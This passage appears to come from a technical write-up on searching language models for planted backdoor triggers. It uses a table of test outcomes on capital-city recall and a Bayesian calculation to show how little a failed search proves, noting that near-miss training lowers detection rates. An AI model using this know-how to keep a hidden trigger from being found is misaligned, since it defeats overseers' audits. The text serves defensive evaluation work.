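| Result on facts | What the tester can say | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The search forces nearly all true and false capitals | The method can force short, known outputs when many prompts work, and is worth trying on the real model. | That it would find a trigger, or that an output it forces reveals a bad disposition |
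| It forces true capitals but few false or invented ones | The method works when the model already favours the answer. Finding nothing in the real model means little. | That the real model has no unusual behaviour to find |
| It finds invented capitals after plain training, but not after near-miss training | Finding nothing is some evidence against a carelessly planted trigger. | That the model has no carefully planted one |
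| It fails on true capitals with known solutions | The method, its settings or its code aren't good enough, and finding nothing in the real model is no reassurance. | That the real model is safe, or that every other method would fail too |

A success on the real model counts even if the method did badly on factual recall, because anyone can run the input and check the result. Whether the input matters still depends on who might plausibly use it and whether the original model reacts the same way.

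A failed search on the real model is harder to interpret, but a tester can put a number on it. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a trigger before the search, and the method finds 88% of triggers of that kind, the rate at which Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected models with the fixed phrase. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of a trigger is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.12}{0.10 \times 0.12 + 0.90} \approx 1.3\%$$

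If the method finds only 5% of such triggers, as might happen after near-miss training, the same calculation gives 9.5%, so the search has barely changed the estimate. The detection rate has to be measured on triggers planted in models similar to the suspect one, and even a 100% success rate on capitals can't substitute for it.
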